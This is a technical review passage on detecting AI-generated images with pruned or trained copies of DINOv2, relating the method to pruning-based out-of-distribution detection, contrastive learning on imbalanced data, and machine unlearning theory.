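In June 2026, Zhou and Wang tested how much the results of training-free detectors depend on details that often appear only in a paper's appendix. They rebuilt two scores, one modelled on AEROBLADE and one on RIGID, and added a simple control based on distances between features. They didn't test pruning or WePe. Their test set had 800 photographs and 100 images from each of seven GenImage generators, so small differences between generators mean little.

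The most serious problem was that the RIGID-style score was sometimes reversed. This happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, and at the highest noise level with six of the seven generators. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's images are locally smooth, which would make their features resistant to noise. The pruning detector doesn't seem to share this weakness. So although both methods compare DINOv2 features, adding noise to the pixels and removing weights evidently affect some images differently.

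Image preparation strongly affected the AEROBLADE-style score. Its AUROC on BigGAN was 91.1% when Zhou and Wang resized the images and 52.8% when they cropped them at their original resolution. On Midjourney, cropping was better, at 98.9% compared with 83.4% for resizing. Changing the network that measured the difference between an image and its reconstruction raised the overall AUROC from 74.0% to 82.5%, a larger gain than many of the gaps between competing detectors. The pruning detector also has to fit images of many sizes to one network, so it needs to be tested with both resizing and cropping.

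Heavy JPEG compression barely affected the RIGID-style score, which fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. One version of the AEROBLADE-style score even improved, from 74.0% to 76.2%. The improvement was partly an artefact of GenImage's mixed file formats. When Zhou and Wang saved everything as high-quality JPEGs first, it halved, and nearly all of what remained came from BigGAN.

The control is weak evidence against the rarity explanation. It measured how far each image's DINOv2 feature was from its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 other photographs, and its AUROC was only 56.8%. It should have done better if generated images were isolated in feature space. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the reference set had only about one photograph per class. Most neighbours would have shown a different kind of object, and the distance would have depended mostly on the image's subject.

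### Compression, blur and evasion

Nie and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blur and random noise at several strengths, and report that their approach still outperformed the detectors they compared it with. Detectors that disturb DINOv2's weights or its input tend to tolerate ordinary image processing fairly well, probably because the network learned in training to ignore many such changes.

The WePe researchers simulated a crude attempt to evade detection by adding noise to generated images and leaving the photographs clean. RIGID's AUROC fell from 83.6% to 34.8%, but WePe's rose from 88.0% to 90.1%, since the noise made the generated images even less like photographs. This is limited evidence that WePe resists evasion, because a detector could do well on this test by recognising noise, and it would then also flag noisy photographs.

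The attack also did not exploit how the detector works. DINOv2 is public, so an attacker could look for small changes that keep an image's features stable. A detector can withstand random noise and still fail against changes chosen to defeat it. Nie and colleagues tested only general image corruption, so it is unknown how well the pruning detector would resist such an attack.

### Backbones that have seen generated images

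Nie and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is future training data. As generated images become common in that data, networks may become as stable on them as on photographs, and the gap that pruning exploits may shrink. *RIGID* and the WePe paper describe DINOv2 as trained without generated images, whereas Nie and colleagues say only that natural images dominated its training data.

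DINOv3, which came out in August 2025, is the obvious replacement. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight*, trained a simple linear classifier on its features and found it far better at detection than the same classifier on DINOv2. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, later reported results for each GenImage generator. Both classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the table gives average accuracy on the five generators least like it, along with accuracy on Chameleon:

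| Detector | Five GenImage generators | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned copy of DINOv2 | 82.2% | 59.2% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 | 79.2% | 60.8% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv3 | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The two DINOv2 detectors do almost equally badly on Chameleon, so the pruning detector's failure there probably comes more from DINOv2's features than from pruning. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that by November 2026, entries built on DINOv3 held nearly all the top places on the latest robustness benchmark.

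It is less certain that DINOv3 improved because it saw generated images. *Simplicity Prevails* shows that links to two large AI art sites became much more common in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from 2023 onwards. Networks trained on recent web images have therefore probably seen generated images, but this doesn't show what DINOv3's training set contained. There is direct evidence of exposure for some recent networks trained with text. They match generated images to the phrase "AI generated", while the original CLIP matches them to words such as "portrait". DINOv3 learned without text, so it can't be tested this way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a fully controlled training experiment.

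One of their own results complicates the exposure explanation. They collected Midjourney images posted after the networks' training had ended, along with private photographs of a campus, so none of these images could have been in the training data. Perception Encoder's accuracy fell from 96.1% on Chameleon to 68.1% on the new images, but DINOv3 still reached 94.5%. DINOv3 can't have memorised these images, although it may have learned from earlier Midjourney ones. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) found that DINOv3 separates real from generated images largely by broad patterns across the whole picture, which carry over from one generator to another. Better features could therefore explain DINOv3's accuracy without any exposure.

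These newer classifiers struggle with photographs in which AI has altered only a small area, and they are less accurate on images that have been heavily compressed or photographed on a screen. The pruning detector also reduces each picture to a single feature, so it may well miss small edits too.

New training data won't affect a detector that keeps using DINOv2, because the network's weights are fixed, but generators whose images are closer to photographs could make it less reliable. Pruning DINOv3 instead will reveal little if that network is as stable on generated images as on photographs, and a linear classifier already works much better.

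Nie and colleagues tested no backbone newer than DINOv2. Running their detector on DINOv3 would test both the detector and their explanation that generated images shift more because they are rare in the training data. If DINOv3 was trained on many generated images and pruning still shifted the features of generated images more than those of real ones, rarity would be an unlikely reason.

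## Other uses of a weakened network to find unusual inputs

Researchers were using pruned networks to find unusual inputs several years before Nie and colleagues built their detector. Some wanted to detect pictures that show none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Others wanted to find the rare images in an unlabelled training set so that the network could learn more from them.

### Pictures of things the network never learned

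A classifier that knows ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten to any picture, even a picture of a house number, and often with high confidence. Researchers call the task of spotting such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. One common measure of confidence is the energy score,

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the raw score for class $k$. For raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 it is 10.0, and for 4, 3 and 3 it is 4.6. Inputs with low scores count as unfamiliar.

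Each raw score is a sum of contributions from the last layer's weights, and many of these contributions are mostly noise. Suppose the score for "airplane" has ten large contributions and 400 small ones. The large ones add up to 12 for airplanes and 9 for some unfamiliar pictures. The small ones average zero, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so their total has a standard deviation of 2. This noise makes the scores for the two kinds of picture overlap, which lowers the AUROC from 100% to about 86%.

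*DICE* (2021) applies this idea to the last layer. Like Wanda, it multiplies each weight by the activation it acts on, averaged over training images. It keeps the weights with the largest products and computes the energy score from those. The usual measure is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For an ImageNet classifier, FPR95 was 58.4% without pruning and 34.8% after DICE removed 70% of the last layer's weights. Removing the same share by magnitude gave 52.8%, and removing weights at random gave 76.3%.

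DICE detects OOD inputs by scoring the pruned network's own confidence, so the pruned network has to keep working well on familiar images. Nie and colleagues detect generated images by scoring the difference between two networks, so pruning only has to hurt performance more on one kind of image than on the other. Random removal therefore still gave them an AUROC of 86%, while in OOD detection it was worse than no pruning.

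### Pruning during training

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, prune the whole network during training. They train it, remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and train again. Nine rounds leave about 13% of the weights. They also average the weights over the last part of training, because they found that OOD detection could vary sharply from one training pass to the next even when accuracy was stable.

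They explain the benefit of pruning with a toy classifier for two classes. One "special" input has an average of 1 for familiar examples of the positive class and 0 for unfamiliar ones. Another $d$ "common" inputs have the same small average, $\eta$, for both. The best classifier for familiar data is

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, 50,000 common inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the score averages 6 for familiar examples and 5 for unfamiliar ones. Its standard deviation is 2.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. Without the common inputs, the averages are 1 and 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the groups overlap less, but the classifier confuses its two familiar classes 16% of the time instead of 0.7%. The common inputs therefore help the classifier tell the two classes apart but make it harder to detect an input that belongs to neither.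 They also have by far the smallest weights, so magnitude pruning would remove them first.

The gains were moderate. With the highest predicted probability as the score, pruning a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 92.9%, and averaging the weights as well raised it to 93.3%. With the same score on ImageNet, the full method gained less than one point on each of three test sets. Random pruning made detection worse here too.

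### Pruning again for every input

In DICE, every input meets the same pruned layer. Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, noticed that the weights DICE keeps can contribute far more to an unfamiliar image's score than they normally do for familiar ones, which makes the network overconfident. Their method, instance-aware test pruning, removes such weights for that image only:

1. For each last-layer weight $W_{ij}$, which connects activation $h_i$ to class $j$, record the mean $\mu_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$ of its contribution $W_{ij}h_i(x)$ over training images of class $j$.
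2. Permanently remove the weights with the lowest mean contributions (30% of them for ImageNet).
3. When an image $x$ arrives, also remove every weight for which

$$\frac{W_{ij}h_i(x) - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}} > \lambda$$

4. Compute the energy score from the remaining weights.

For ImageNet, $\lambda$ is 1.5. If a weight normally contributes 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is kept for an image where it contributes 0.7 and removed for one where it contributes 0.9. Familiar images lose some weights too. If the contributions follow a bell curve, as Xu and Yang assume, about 7% of them will exceed the limit even for an ordinary image of the right class. The method works as long as unfamiliar images lose more. The original layer still classifies the images, so accuracy doesn't change.

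Choosing the weights takes only a few labelled training images per class. Thirty per class gave nearly the same results as the full ImageNet training set, and even two per class brought FPR95 down to about 29%. Xu and Yang chose the pruning share and $\lambda$ using images of random noise, so unlike Nie and colleagues, they needed no examples of the inputs they wanted to detect.

The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images. ASH-S is a rival method that adjusts the activations, not the weights.

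| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no pruning | 26.6 / 94.6 | 68.5 / 81.2 | 58.4 / 86.2 |
| DICE | 20.8 / 95.2 | 49.7 / 87.2 | 34.8 / 90.8 |
| ITP | 16.7 / 96.6 | 35.0 / 91.4 | 22.5 / 94.6 |
| ASH-S | 15.1 / 96.6 | 41.4 / 90.0 | 22.8 / 95.1 |

Xu and Yang write that ITP consistently surpasses ASH, but on its own ITP is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-100. The two kinds of pruning work better together than separately. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 34.0% with the fixed cut alone, 51.4% with the cut for each image alone, and 22.5% with both. According to Xu and Yang, noise from the weakest weights hides the overconfident ones until the fixed cut removes the noise.

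These methods work much better on pictures that are very different from the training images. On a benchmark of objects that closely resemble ImageNet's classes, ITP raised the energy score's AUROC only from 75.9% to 77.4%, and DICE lowered it to 73.1%. On images less similar to ImageNet, ITP raised it from 89.5% to 94.2%. The generated-image detector has the same weakness.

### Finding rare examples during training

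*Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares a network with its pruned copy, as Nie and colleagues do, but uses the difference to train the network. Both papers build on Hooker and colleagues' findings.

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. A standard version, SimCLR, makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. It then trains the network to give these two versions similar features and to give different images different ones. For an image whose two versions have features $v$ and $v^+$, the loss is

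$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau} + \sum_{v^-} e^{v\cdot v^-/\tau}}$$

where the $v^-$ are features of other images and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Jiang and colleagues changed one thing. The first version of the image goes through the full network and the second through a magnitude-pruned copy, at 90% sparsity for CIFAR and 30% for ImageNet. They choose which weights to zero again at the start of each pass through the data. The copy shares all its remaining weights with the full network.

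If pruning shifts an image's feature, $v\cdot v^+$ falls and the loss rises. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and there are ten other images, each with a similarity of 0 to this one. An image that pruning hardly affects might have $v\cdot v^+ = 0.9$, which gives a loss of 0.98. If pruning lowers the similarity to 0.5, the loss is 1.54, and the training signal that pulls the two versions together is about 26% stronger. The network therefore learns more from images that pruning disturbs, without needing their class labels.

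Jiang and colleagues tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR, in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They trained a linear classifier on the finished features, once with the labels of the full balanced dataset and once with only 1% of them. These are the accuracies without and with the pruned copy:

| Test | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
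| CIFAR-10, all labels | 78.2 → 86.4 | 76.2 → 81.8 | 71.4 → 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100, all labels | 50.1 → 58.5 | 47.8 → 55.7 | 43.4 → 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% of labels | 76.1 → 76.6 | 68.0 → 70.0 | 54.2 → 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% of labels | 30.7 → 29.7 | 21.9 → 25.4 | 16.0 → 20.6 |

The results fit the explanation well when few labels are used, because nearly all the gain went to the middle and rare classes. They fit poorly when all the labels are used, since common classes gained about as much as rare ones on CIFAR-100 and more on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues also trained plain SimCLR on a balanced set with as many images as long-tailed CIFAR-100. It reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 47.1% on the long-tailed set, so the imbalance had not lowered average accuracy. Using the pruned copy raised accuracy on the long-tailed set to 55.5%, so most of that gain must come from something other than correcting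 the imbalance.

One of their checks uses the same score as the generated-image detector. They took the 1% of CIFAR-100 test images whose features before and after pruning had the lowest cosine similarity, and counted how many came from each group of classes. Middle and rare classes were over-represented, and the share from rare classes tended to grow during training. But the shares they plot lie roughly between 20% and 45%, compared with about a third each if there were no effect, so many of the selected images are not from rare classes. The sample is also small, since 1% of this test set is only 100 images.

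One control experiment replaced pruning with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units at each step. At a dropout rate of 90%, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 22%. This shows that random damage can ruin training, but zeroing a fixed random set of weights would be a fairer comparison because the damage wouldn't change at every step.

### A theory of pruning under imbalance

In February 2026, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, gave a mathematical account of why pruning might help rare features. Here a feature is an underlying ingredient of the data, such as a stripe or a wheel. They assume that:

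- each piece of an input is a sum of a few features out of $d$ possible ones, plus random noise that may be stronger than the features themselves;
- feature $j$ appears with a frequency proportional to $\epsilon_j$, which is smaller for rare features;
- two versions of one image contain the same features with different noise, while different images are independent;
- the network has one attention head followed by one fully connected layer.

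Their first theorem is about training without pruning. A neuron learns a feature with a strength proportional to $\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max}$, so neurons for rare features end up with small weights. Of the network's $m$ neurons, the number that specialise in a given feature is at least of the order of

$$m\, d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

With ten equally common features, this guarantees about one neuron in ten for each feature, ignoring constants. If the most common feature is twice as common as the rarest, it guarantees only one in 10,000. Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalance reduces the number of specialised neurons, but a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the actual number falls.

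The main theorem covers training with pruning. At each step, the method switches off the share $\alpha$ of neurons with the smallest weights, computes the loss without them, and then updates all the neurons, including those it switched off. Neurons for the rarest feature have the smallest weights, so they are switched off first. Images containing that feature then get a higher loss and have more influence on the update. According to the theorem, the rare feature grows by order $\alpha/d$ per step, while other features grow by at most order $\alpha/d^2$. By the end of training, neurons that specialise in the rare feature represent it about as strongly as other neurons represent common features, however rare it is.

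This explains why small weights would carry rare features, which Nie and colleagues' Proposition 3.4 does not. But the theorem requires pruning so light that it removes only neurons for the rarest feature. Jiang and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-100 with about 90% of the weights removed, far beyond that limit. Liao and colleagues also send both versions of each image through the pruned network, so their theory doesn't cover comparing a full network with its pruned copy.

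Pruning was tested on long-tailed datasets. A dataset's imbalance ratio is the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy without → with pruning | Gap without → with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9 → 91.5 | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.3 → 84.9 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
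| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 3.9 → 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2 → 81.3 | 5.7 → 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 51.2 → 56.3 | 2.5 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 49.3 → 56.1 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1 → 54.9 | 7.1 → 4.4 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2 → 65.1 | 8.5 → 7.2 |

The smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 are the best support for the theory. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by several points while the gap barely changed. The larger gains at higher ratios are also hard to interpret, because researchers make these datasets more unequal by discarding images, which leaves less training data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, plain SimCLR scored 91.2% when trained on all of CIFAR-10, 80.9% on a balanced set the size of the long-tailed one, and 75.6% on the long-tailed set itself, so about two-thirds of the drop came from having fewer images. Pruning may help partly because it lets the network cope with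 a small dataset.

### Rare, mislabelled, corrupted or hard

A long-tailed version of CIFAR is a convenient test because the researchers chose which classes to make rare. In an ordinary dataset, an image can also stand out because it is mislabelled, blurred or intrinsically difficult, and Hooker and colleagues' PIEs were a mixture of this sort. The reason matters in practice because a network should learn more from a rare image, but extra training is wasted on a corrupted image and harmful on a mislabelled one.

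Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, look for rare images by tracking each image's loss during training instead of using a pruned copy. They apply stronger alterations to images whose loss stays high. A corrupted image could also keep a high loss, so this signal doesn't remove the ambiguity between rare and corrupted images.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) reports that existing scores tend to be similar for rare, complex and mislabelled examples, and proposes a way to separate them. The method trains a network on one half of the data, continues training on the other half alone, and records when the network forgets each example from the first half. The network forgot mislabelled examples first, forgot rare ones slowly, and remembered complex ones. It probably forgot mislabelled examples sooner than rare ones because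 the second half contains many correctly labelled images that contradict a wrong label, but little that contradicts a rare example. This would also explain the method's main failure, where the network forgot mislabelled examples from rare groups about as late as correctly labelled rare ones.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found a similar problem with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's prediction is. Entropy stayed high during training for mislabelled images, but it could also stay high for difficult images with the right label. One example compared a harmless mole mislabelled as melanoma with a correctly labelled mole that was hard to recognise. The two kinds of image differed in that the network's predictions persistently disagreed with the given label for mislabelled images but sometimes agreed with it for difficult ones.

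Both solutions need labels and a record of how the network behaved during training. A probe that compares two finished networks on one new image has neither. WePe gave cartoons scores similar to those of generated images, so the scores alone could not be used to distinguish the two.

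## Forgetting trained from data, and what the data buy

Nie and colleagues built a second detector using examples of the images to detect. These examples let them choose a more specific change to the weights than magnitude pruning does. The detector uses the same score as the first, but they make the copy by training instead of pruning.

### Training the copy

Training keeps the copy's features close to the original's on natural images and moves them away on generated ones. The loss is

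$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{natural}}\big[c(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{generated}}\big[\max(0,\ \gamma - c(x))\big]$$

where $c(x)$ measures how much the two networks' features for image $x$ differ. The natural term rises when the copy drifts from the original on photographs. The generated term is meant to fall to zero once the difference reaches the margin $\gamma$, so that training stops working on images it has already separated. Nie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 20.

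For $c(x)$ they use cross-entropy, which normally compares a classifier's predictions with the right answers. They scale both features to length 1, then treat one of them, $a$, as raw scores and the other, $b$, as the target:

$$c = -\,a\cdot b + \Big(\sum_i b_i\Big)\log\sum_j e^{a_j}$$

The product $a\cdot b$ is the cosine similarity. Suppose $b$ is the original's feature, which training can't change, and its entries sum to zero. Then $c$ is minus the similarity, which never exceeds 1, so no image can reach a margin of 20. A generated image with a similarity of 0.9 adds 20.9 to the loss, and one with a similarity of 0.6 adds 20.6. Training keeps lowering the similarity however low it already is, and the margin of 20 doesn't affect training. With 1,024 entries the logarithm is always close to 6.9, so the entries of $b$ would have to sum to about 3 before the margin had any effect. This may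 be why the detector's performance hardly depended on $\gamma$ in their tests.

Nie and colleagues don't retrain the whole network. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition; both are 8. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, $A$ and $B$ together hold 16,384 numbers. The detector adapts the query and value matrices in blocks 18, 19 and 20, so training adjusts about 98,000 numbers, or 0.03% of the size of the network. The products of $A$ and $B$ can still change every entry of those six matrices. Training makes three passes through the data, which include JPEG-compressed and blurred images.

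In the first-order account, magnitude pruning does not control $J(x)\Delta\theta$. Training optimizes $\Delta\theta$ to make $J(x)\Delta\theta$ small for photographs and large for generated images, a gap that Proposition 3.4 has to assume.

The training resembles SCRUB, an established unlearning method. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes SCRUB as making a model diverge from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. But DINOv2 probably never trained on the generated images that Nie and colleagues use as a forget set. If so, retraining DINOv2 without them would give the same network, and unlearning in the strict sense would change nothing. The copy has learned to respond differently to generated images, but no test shows that it has forgotten anything about them.

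### How much the examples improve detection

| Benchmark | Measure | Pruned copy | Trained copy | Generated images used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AUROC | 92.20% | 98.29% | ProGAN |
| LSUN bedrooms | AUROC | 91.66% | 98.33% | ProGAN |
| DiffusionForensics | Accuracy | 88.5% | 95.4% | ProGAN |
| GenImage | Accuracy | 81.8% | 89.7% | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| DRCT-2M | Accuracy | 76.69% | 94.50% | Stable Diffusion 2 |
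| Chameleon | Accuracy | 59.17% | 60.59% | ProGAN |
| Chameleon | Accuracy | 59.17% | 71.15% | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Chameleon | Accuracy | 59.17% | 72.89% | All of GenImage |

On ImageNet, the share of pairs the detector ranks wrongly falls from 7.8% to 1.7%. None of these images came from ProGAN, so what the copy learned carries over to other generators. On frames from Sora and Open-Sora, the average AUROC rises from 90.45% to 96.46%.

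The benefit of training depends on the generator. On GenImage, the trained copy beats the pruned copy by an average of 14 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, whose images resemble those it was trained on, but by only 4 points on the other five generators. The pruned copy does better on two of those five, scoring 77.7% against 74.5% on ADM and 87.3% against 85.1% on BigGAN. The trained copy averages 86.4% across the five, about the same as the trained detector DRCT.

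The copy trained on ProGAN images is 92.2% accurate on the Stable Diffusion 1 images in DiffusionForensics, slightly worse than the pruned copy's 93.1%. The copy trained on Stable Diffusion 2 images averages 99% on the 13 sets in DRCT-2M that don't contain reconstructed photographs, compared with 78% for the pruned copy. On the three sets of reconstructions, it is only about 6 points better than the pruned copy.

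On Chameleon, training on ProGAN examples adds only 1.4 points to pruning. Switching to Stable Diffusion 1.4 examples adds another 10.6 points, and including GenImage's seven other generators adds only 1.7 more. Having one relevant generator in the training set evidently matters more than having many. The learning method also matters, since AIDE reached just 63.89% after training on all of GenImage.

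Still, 72.89% isn't a good result when calling every image natural would score 57.1%. Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier on DINOv3 reached 92.4% after training only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so a better backbone improved accuracy on difficult images more than better training examples did.

Training does make the choice among older backbones less important:

| Backbone | Pruned copy | Trained copy |
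|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92.20% | 98.29% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 88.12% | 97.96% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 85.92% | 97.63% |

The spread shrinks from more than 6 points to less than 1. CLIP must therefore also capture the useful differences between photographs and generated images, and pruning just brings them out less well. Nie and colleagues didn't try the trained version on the backbones where pruning did worst, such as MoCo and the smallest DINOv2.

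Training with LoRA takes about an hour and a half, and the finished detector is as fast as the pruned one. Training every weight instead took two and a half hours and raised the AUROC only from 98.29% to 98.37%. A linear classifier on the unchanged features took 34 minutes to train and reached 87.83%.

That last comparison leaves the source of the improvement unclear, because the linear classifier can't change anything inside DINOv2. The fair control would be an ordinary classifier trained with the same LoRA matrices on the same images. If that classifier also reached 98%, the gain would come from adapting the inner layers, and comparing two copies would add nothing.

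### What the forget set and the retain set each contribute

The trained detector has examples of both what to change and what to preserve. Unlearning methods with both kinds of examples have the most control, and several use it to limit how much of the network they change. SalUn, for instance, updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

Even so, it is hard to keep the whole retain set intact when some of it resembles the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore work in two phases. They first raise the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on the less related retained examples. They then restore accuracy on the closely related ones, restricting each step to directions that don't undo the forgetting.

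For simple models, a single formula shows what each set is for. Suppose a model has weights $w^*$ after training on $n$ examples, and $m$ of them must go. The Newton update, as Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give it in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, is

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L(F; w^*)$$

where $\nabla L(F; w^*)$ is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and $H_R$ is the Hessian on the retain set. The retain set's own gradient isn't needed, because the two sets' gradients cancel at the end of training and either one gives the other.

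A model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, learns their average, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the curvature is 1, and $m/(n-m)$ is 1/4. The update to delete the 10 therefore moves the weight by −1.5 to 2.5, the average of the other four numbers. The result is exact because the loss is quadratic.

With other losses the update misses the retrained weights by some distance. If that distance is at most $\Delta$, random noise can hide it. Adding normally distributed noise to every weight, with standard deviation

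$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

is enough to satisfy the formal definition of unlearning. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 4.8 times $\Delta$, so a loose bound on the error makes the model much noisier. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear classifiers with a suitable penalty on their weights meet this condition. Deep networks don't.

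### Unlearning without the retain set

Without the retain set, the curvature needed for the Newton update can't be computed directly. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from a surrogate dataset, such as public images of the same kind. They add more noise the more the surrogate differs from the original data in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

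This gives a formal guarantee only if that distance is known, and computing it requires the original data. In practice the method estimates the distance with further models, so the guarantee becomes approximate too. On CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier, the unlearned model was 77.3% accurate on the deleted images. The retrained model was 77.8% accurate on those images and 76.9% accurate on new ones. A linear classifier seems to memorise so little here that there may have been hardly anything to remove. The published comparison omits the model's accuracy before unlearning.

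In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) use only the trained model and the forget set, without a surrogate. They shift the weights slightly in many random directions, record how the loss on the forget set changes, and estimate the curvature that best fits these changes. They assume that the loss on the retained data would have changed by about the same amount.

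For small shifts, this procedure estimates the curvature of the loss on the forget set. Each change in the loss has a part that comes from the gradient, which reverses when the shift reverses, and a part that comes from the curvature, which doesn't. Over many random shifts, the gradient part averages out of the fit, leaving only the curvature. The method should therefore work when the deleted examples are a fair sample of the whole dataset and work badly when they are all of one kind, such as a single class.

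Ahmed and colleagues' main tests use random samples. With a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, their method matched the retrained model when they deleted 5% of the training images. It was 2 to 4 points less accurate at 10%, and 14 to 15 points less at 15%. At 10%, increasing the number of random shifts from 250 to 1,000 cut the gap from about 15 points to at most 1. Other methods that use only the forget set did far worse. Gradient ascent, for example, left the model with 51.9% accuracy on new images, compared with 70% for Ahmed and colleagues' method and 72% for retraining.

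They prove that the gradient on the retained data stays small after the update, so the new weights are close to the best ones for those data. The bound contains the largest difference between the two sets' changes in loss, which nobody can measure once the retained data are gone. The proof is also limited to linear models and linear approximations of deep networks.

Other methods use substitutes for the retained examples. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to change the model's answer, and confines the update to a limited set of directions. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) uses the classifier's final weights to represent each class. Adding noise to those weights lowered accuracy on the retained classes but left accuracy on the forgotten ones near zero. Poor substitutes mostly damage what the model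 should keep, so testing only the forgotten class would miss the problem.

### When the forget set is not enough

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that some deletion requests are impossible to meet with only the model and the forget set. Its simplest example is a learner that returns the smallest positively labelled number. The learner returns 3 whether those numbers are 3, 4 and 8 or 3, 7 and 8. After a request to delete the 3, retraining would give 4 in the first case and 7 in the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same request both times, so it can't give the right answer in both cases.

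The general argument counts probability. Suppose $N$ datasets lead to the same model but to $N$ different models once the same examples are gone. The unlearning method has a single distribution of outputs for all of them. To come within $\varepsilon$ of each retrained model, it must give each one a probability of at least about $e^{-\varepsilon}$. These probabilities can't total more than 1, so

$$N e^{-\varepsilon} \le 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln N$$

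This simplified version ignores small errors in the output. With ten datasets, $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.3, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of ten. A support vector machine is a standard linear classifier whose position depends on only a few training examples. Radić and colleagues prove that no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for this classifier on every dataset, even when only one example must be forgotten.

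They also calculate how much more a model would have to store to support exact deletion. In their construction, if there are 1,024 times as many possible numbers as training examples, the smallest positive number carries 10 bits of information about the training set, but supporting the exact deletion of any 100 examples takes at least 1,000 bits. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, they construct datasets for which every fitted weight is zero. The weights therefore contain no information about which of these datasets produced them, but the information needed for later deletions grows in proportion to the number of examples.

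These are worst cases, so they don't contradict Ahmed and colleagues' good results with small random deletions. A large network may also have memorised enough to support deletion. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that information.

Pruning tends to remove exceptions that depend on few examples, and this kind of detail might be needed to carry out a later deletion request. A heavily pruned network could therefore be harder to make forget using the forget set alone, even though Jia and colleagues found that sparsity helps unlearning when other training data are available. Nobody seems to have tested this possibility.

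### Unlearning after the forget set is gone

Most unlearning methods require a company to keep the data that someone has asked it to delete. Companies often process requests in batches, so the data may stay in storage for months. RELOAD, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using the retain set and one record from training instead.

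The record is the gradient of the total loss on all the training data, saved when training ends. Since the total loss is a sum over examples, the forget set's gradient follows by subtraction:

$$\nabla L(F) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(R)$$

RELOAD then has three steps:

1. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set.
2. For each weight, divide the size of the forget set's gradient by the size of the full gradient, and reset the weights with the lowest ratios to new starting values.
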